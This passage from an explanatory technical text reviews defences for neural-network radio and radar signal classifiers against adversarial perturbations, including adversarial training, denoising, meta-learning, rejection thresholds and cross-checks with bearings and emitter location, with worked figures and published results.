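Training on single-step FGSM attacks gave almost no protection against many-step PGD attacks. A test that used only FGSM would have made this defence look effective. Even the best network misclassified about half of the signals under the strongest attack. Adversarial training also harmed recognition of some signal types more than others. When the network labelled a signal as a 45-baud teleprinter transmission, it was right 91% of the time before adversarial training and 75% afterwards. The 18 types include a very similar 50-baud version,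 and a network that has learned to ignore small changes may be worse at telling the two apart. Adversarial training could make the Frank and P1 radar codes harder to distinguish for the same reason.

Adversarial training works best when it matches the attack. Zhang and colleagues, who compared surrogate attacks on wireless signals, trained a separate classifier for each of several perturbation strengths. Another network estimates the perturbation strength of each incoming signal and passes the signal to the matching classifier. It identified the correct strength out of four 72% of the time, but classified 31% of unaltered signals as attacked. The system raised accuracy under the strongest attack from about 10% to about 60%. But a version trained on FGSM improved accuracy against DeepFool by only about 8 percentage points at SNRs above 0 dB.

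### Removing the change before classification

A denoiser tries to restore the original signal before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained one on unaltered communication signals only. During training, the software mixes each signal x with random noise n:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n,

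and the network produces an estimate x̂ of the original. The published loss compares rates of change along the path from noise to signal, but it simplifies to

L = E[ ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)² ],

so an error counts 100 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0. When the denoiser is in use, the listener supplies the received signal and a value of t, which sets how much noise the network should expect. If signal and noise have equal power before mixing, a t of 0.85 corresponds to noise 15 dB below the signal.

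| Value of t | Accuracy, no attack | Strongest PGD attack | Strongest DeepFool attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 37.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 34.1% | 71.5% |

At 0.70 the attack makes little difference, because the denoiser has already removed much of what distinguishes the 24 modulations. Higher values preserve more of the signal but also more of a strong perturbation. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 after considering accuracy with and without attacks, so the results of these attacks may have influenced the choice.

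They then compared the denoiser with adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on PGD attacks. They report the denoiser's accuracy gains over adversarial training as relative percentages. The 10.20% gain on unaltered signals is about 6.5 percentage points, and the gain of at least 20.58% under PGD is at least 6 points. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, accuracy was 60.1% with the denoiser and 30.2% with adversarial training. Against an attack that uses momentum, the denoiser's advantage shrank to as little as 4.09%, or about one point. The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on a graphics processor, and adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

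Earlier denoisers failed against stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the autoencoder kept accuracy at 50% under the weakest of three attacks, but accuracy fell to near 10% as the attacks grew stronger.

A denoiser trained on known waveforms may also make an unfamiliar waveform more like them. A war reserve mode could then resemble a listed type by the time it reaches the classifier, and the ELINT listener would lose the evidence that it was new.

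### Training for attacks and changed conditions together

A classifier also loses accuracy when the noise, reflections or equipment differ from those in its training data. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, trained a modulation classifier to cope with such changes and with attacks at the same time.

Meta-learning aims to find, before deployment, classifier weights that adapt quickly to a new attack. In each training round, the software picks an attack method and a surrogate network and uses them to alter the signals. It briefly trains a copy of the classifier on some of these signals and tests the copy on the rest. It then adjusts the original classifier's weights so that the next copy will do better after the same brief training.

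After deployment, a second network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal came from the old or new conditions. The classifier's early layers learn to produce features that make this impossible, so the features depend less on the conditions. This step uses unlabelled signals from the new conditions and a few labelled ones.

The team trained on one simulated collection and tested on another with harder channel conditions, using the seven modulations found in both. The table gives the error rate under attack. Results in the last two columns use ten labelled signals per modulation.

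| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Ordinary retraining | Adaptation to new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Unaltered signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning over many attacks | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

The full method still misclassified about two signals in five, though that is less than half the 85.7% error rate expected from guessing among seven modulations.

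The attacks in the test were also only partly new. Owfi and colleagues combined five attack methods with eleven surrogate designs and held out five of the 55 pairs for testing. Each method belongs to eleven pairs, so every method was still available in training.

The need for labelled signals is a bigger obstacle for ELINT. A friendly communications transmitter can send known signals to train the receiver, but the operator of a foreign radar has no reason to. Analysts would have to label the intercepts themselves, and any deceptive pulse they mislabelled would become part of the data used for adaptation.

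### Rejecting doubtful inputs

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021) considered a transmitter that alters its own signal to stop a hostile listener from recognising the modulation. They found that the effect of a calculated change grows as the signal passes through the network's layers. By the last layer, it is much larger than that of random noise of the same power.

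Their defence takes the features z from the last layer and compares them with stored training examples zᵢ. Each modulation gets a score:

S(z) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b.

The weights aᵢ and the constant b come from training, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from every stored example, the exponentials are close to zero, so each modulation's score is close to its constant. If no score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the signal. The team also added noise to the training signals and softened the labels, so that the correct modulation counted as 0.91 instead of 1. Both steps are meant to make the network less overconfident.

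The threshold rejected 10% of the unaltered signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly. The table shows results for some modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. For the system with rejection, an attacked signal counts as a success if the system labelled it correctly or rejected it.

| Modulation | −20 dB change, undefended | −20 dB, with rejection | −10 dB change, undefended | −10 dB, with rejection |
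|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Four-phase | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight-phase | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Frequency-shift (GFSK) | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |

Against the stronger change, the system accepted a wrong label for at least 93% of the phase-modulated signals. Barker and polyphase radar codes also rely on phase, so they might be just as hard to protect, although nobody seems to have tested this. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) combines rejection with adversarial training and softened labels, and reports better results than the 2021 system.

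### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows that the listener uses a denoiser D can include it in the calculation:

maximise L(f(D(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a simple denoiser replaces each pair of neighbouring samples with their average. A change of +0.2 and −0.2 disappears, but a change of +0.2 and +0.2 passes through intact. An informed attacker would use only changes that survive the averaging. To get past a rejection system, the attacker has to produce a wrong label and push that label's score above the threshold.

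| Defence | How the test computed the attack | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Training with mixed signals | FGSM and PGD, apparently on the finished network | Apparently |
| Separate classifiers for each strength | On the network before retraining | No |
| Denoising | No attack computed through the denoiser | Apparently not |
| Joint training | On surrogate networks | No |
| Rejection, 2021 version | Through the network and the rejection rule | Yes |

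Only the 2021 rejection test was clearly designed around the whole defence, but its attack takes a single step. A many-step attack would probably do more damage, judging by how badly FGSM training failed against PGD. The abstract of the paper on separate classifiers refers to an attacker with "perfect knowledge", but in the described procedure the attacker steals the network before the defence changes it. An attacker with the finished system could try to make it misestimate the strength of the perturbation and choose the wrong classifier.

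A defence that works only while it stays secret still has some value, but the advantage ends once the other side takes the defence into account, as with the Wi-Fi eavesdropper's spectrogram. A captured receiver could reveal the defence.

### Checking the answer against other measurements

Cross-checking limits which wrong answers the listener will accept, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. One check against deceptive pulse timing is to look for the frame period. Other checks use the radar's position and hardware.

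| Measurement | What it can rule out | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A known radar that is somewhere else | Transmit from another direction |
| Location | A type that does not operate there | Move, or imitate a type that fits |
| Platform movement | A fixed site, or an aircraft in flight | Move like the imitated platform |
| Scan pattern | A type with a different rotation time | Change how the antenna scans |
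| Second receiver | An error caused by one receiver's noise or timing | Mislead both receivers |

The listener can also check the modulation within each pulse, which stays the same when an operator changes only the PRI. *Efficient FPGA Implementation of Convolutional Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory*, a paper on hardware for recognising radar emitters, argues that the conventional PDW can no longer fully describe a radar pulse and that intrapulse modulation has become an important addition.

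The invented type A radar imitates type B by cutting its PRI to 700 µs, and the simple PRI classifier gave B a probability of 99.3%. In this example, type A is a land radar and type B is carried only on ships. An aircraft flying north over the sea measures the radar at a bearing of 45°, and 40 km later at 90°. The two bearing lines cross 40 km east of the second point. The coast runs north to south 33 km east of the flight path, so the radar is 7 km inland.

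This conflict is only as reliable as the bearings. If both are wrong by 1° in the least favourable directions, the estimated position moves about 2 km west and is still on land. Errors of 10°, the worst typical for a simple warning receiver, could move it 15 km west, which is 8 km out to sea. The listener can also check whether the radar moves. A ship travelling at 8 metres per second covers almost 29 km in an hour, so a radar that stays in one place for that long is not on a ship under way, though it could be on one at anchor.

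The listener can combine the evidence by multiplying odds. If the two types are equally common, the odds from the PRI alone are 148 to 1 in favour of B. Ship radars may occasionally go ashore for tests, so suppose a position 7 km inland is only 200 times as likely for type A as for type B. The combined odds for B are then 148 to 200, a probability of 43%. The listener should also allow for deception. If there is a 5% chance that a type A radar would imitate B's PRI, the PRI can favour B by at most 20 to 1, however closely it matches.

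| Evidence | Probability of B, deception ignored | Probability of B, 5% chance of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| PRI only | 99.3% | 95% |
| PRI and location | 43% | 8% |

Two receivers can locate the radar without waiting for an aircraft to move. The difference between a pulse's arrival times at the two receivers places the radar on a curve, which a bearing can narrow to a point. If the receivers are 30 km apart, the difference is at most 100 µs, much shorter than the 700 µs PRI, so they can easily match their records of the same pulse. Changing the PRI doesn't affect the difference, because both receivers time the same pulse.

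An operator who expects these checks will choose a false identity that passes them. A coastal radar could imitate another coastal type with a similar rotation time, and the listener would then see nothing suspicious in its location. The operator could also put a transmitter on a boat, but this requires both a boat and a transmitter, and the listener may eventually track the boat back to port.

### When the checks share an error

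Multiplying odds assumes that the pieces of evidence fail independently. Suppose an altered pulse fools a receiver's network 60% of the time. If two receivers fail independently, it fools both 36% of the time. If both use the same network and the change survives reception equally well at each, it fools both 60% of the time, so the second receiver's agreement adds no evidence. Two different networks can also agree on a wrong answer if they share a threat library that contains a wrong entry.

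When there are only two possible answers, a majority vote among independent networks reduces errors only if each network is usually right. If an attack fools each of three networks 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues averaged the answers of six networks, three using samples and three using frequencies. Under a weak attack, this average was more accurate than their own defence at SNRs between −10 and 5 dB, but less accurate above 5 dB.

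The bearings used in a position check can also share an error. Suppose the aircraft's direction-finding antenna is misaligned, so that every bearing reads 10° too low. The two bearings become 35° and 80°, and the estimated position moves to a point 1 km out to sea, where a ship radar is plausible. A third bearing from halfway along the route would point only about 2° away from that false position, so the three bearings would appear to agree. More bearings from the same antenna would not reveal the misalignment, but a receiver on another aircraft might.

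### The price of more "unknown" answers

A rejection still leaves the listener without an identification. Suppose a system labels 5 of 100 attacked pulses correctly, rejects 55 and mislabels 40. The scoring rule in the 2021 rejection test counts both correct labels and rejections as successes, so the system would score 60%. But a radar operator who only wanted to hide the radar's type would have succeeded with 95 of the 100 pulses.

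False rejections also take up analysts' time. At the 10% rate in that test, 1,000 ordinary intercepts a day would produce 100 false rejections, which would take analysts 25 hours to check at 15 minutes each. An operator could add to this work by having many radars send pulses designed to be rejected, which is easier than making them all impersonate a chosen type. If the listener then lowered the threshold to reduce the workload, a later impersonation would be more likely to get through.

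The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrong label costs c_w and an "unknown" costs c_u, the listener should accept a label only when its probability p satisfies

p ≥ 1 − c_u / c_w.

For an ELINT analyst who has days to decide, an "unknown" might do a twentieth as much harm as a wrong label, so the system should accept only labels with a probability of at least 95%. An aircrew has only seconds to react, so an "unknown" might do half as much harm as a wrong label, and a label with a probability of 50% would be worth showing. These thresholds assume that the probabilities are accurate, but an impersonation attack is designed to make the system assign a high probability to a wrong label.

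The listener can reduce the number of reports by grouping rejected pulses by emitter, so that a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second produces only one. It can also report what it knows about a radar it can't identify. A report such as "Unknown type, 7 km inland, rotating every four seconds" gives an aircrew enough information to change course, even though the library can't supply a countermeasure.
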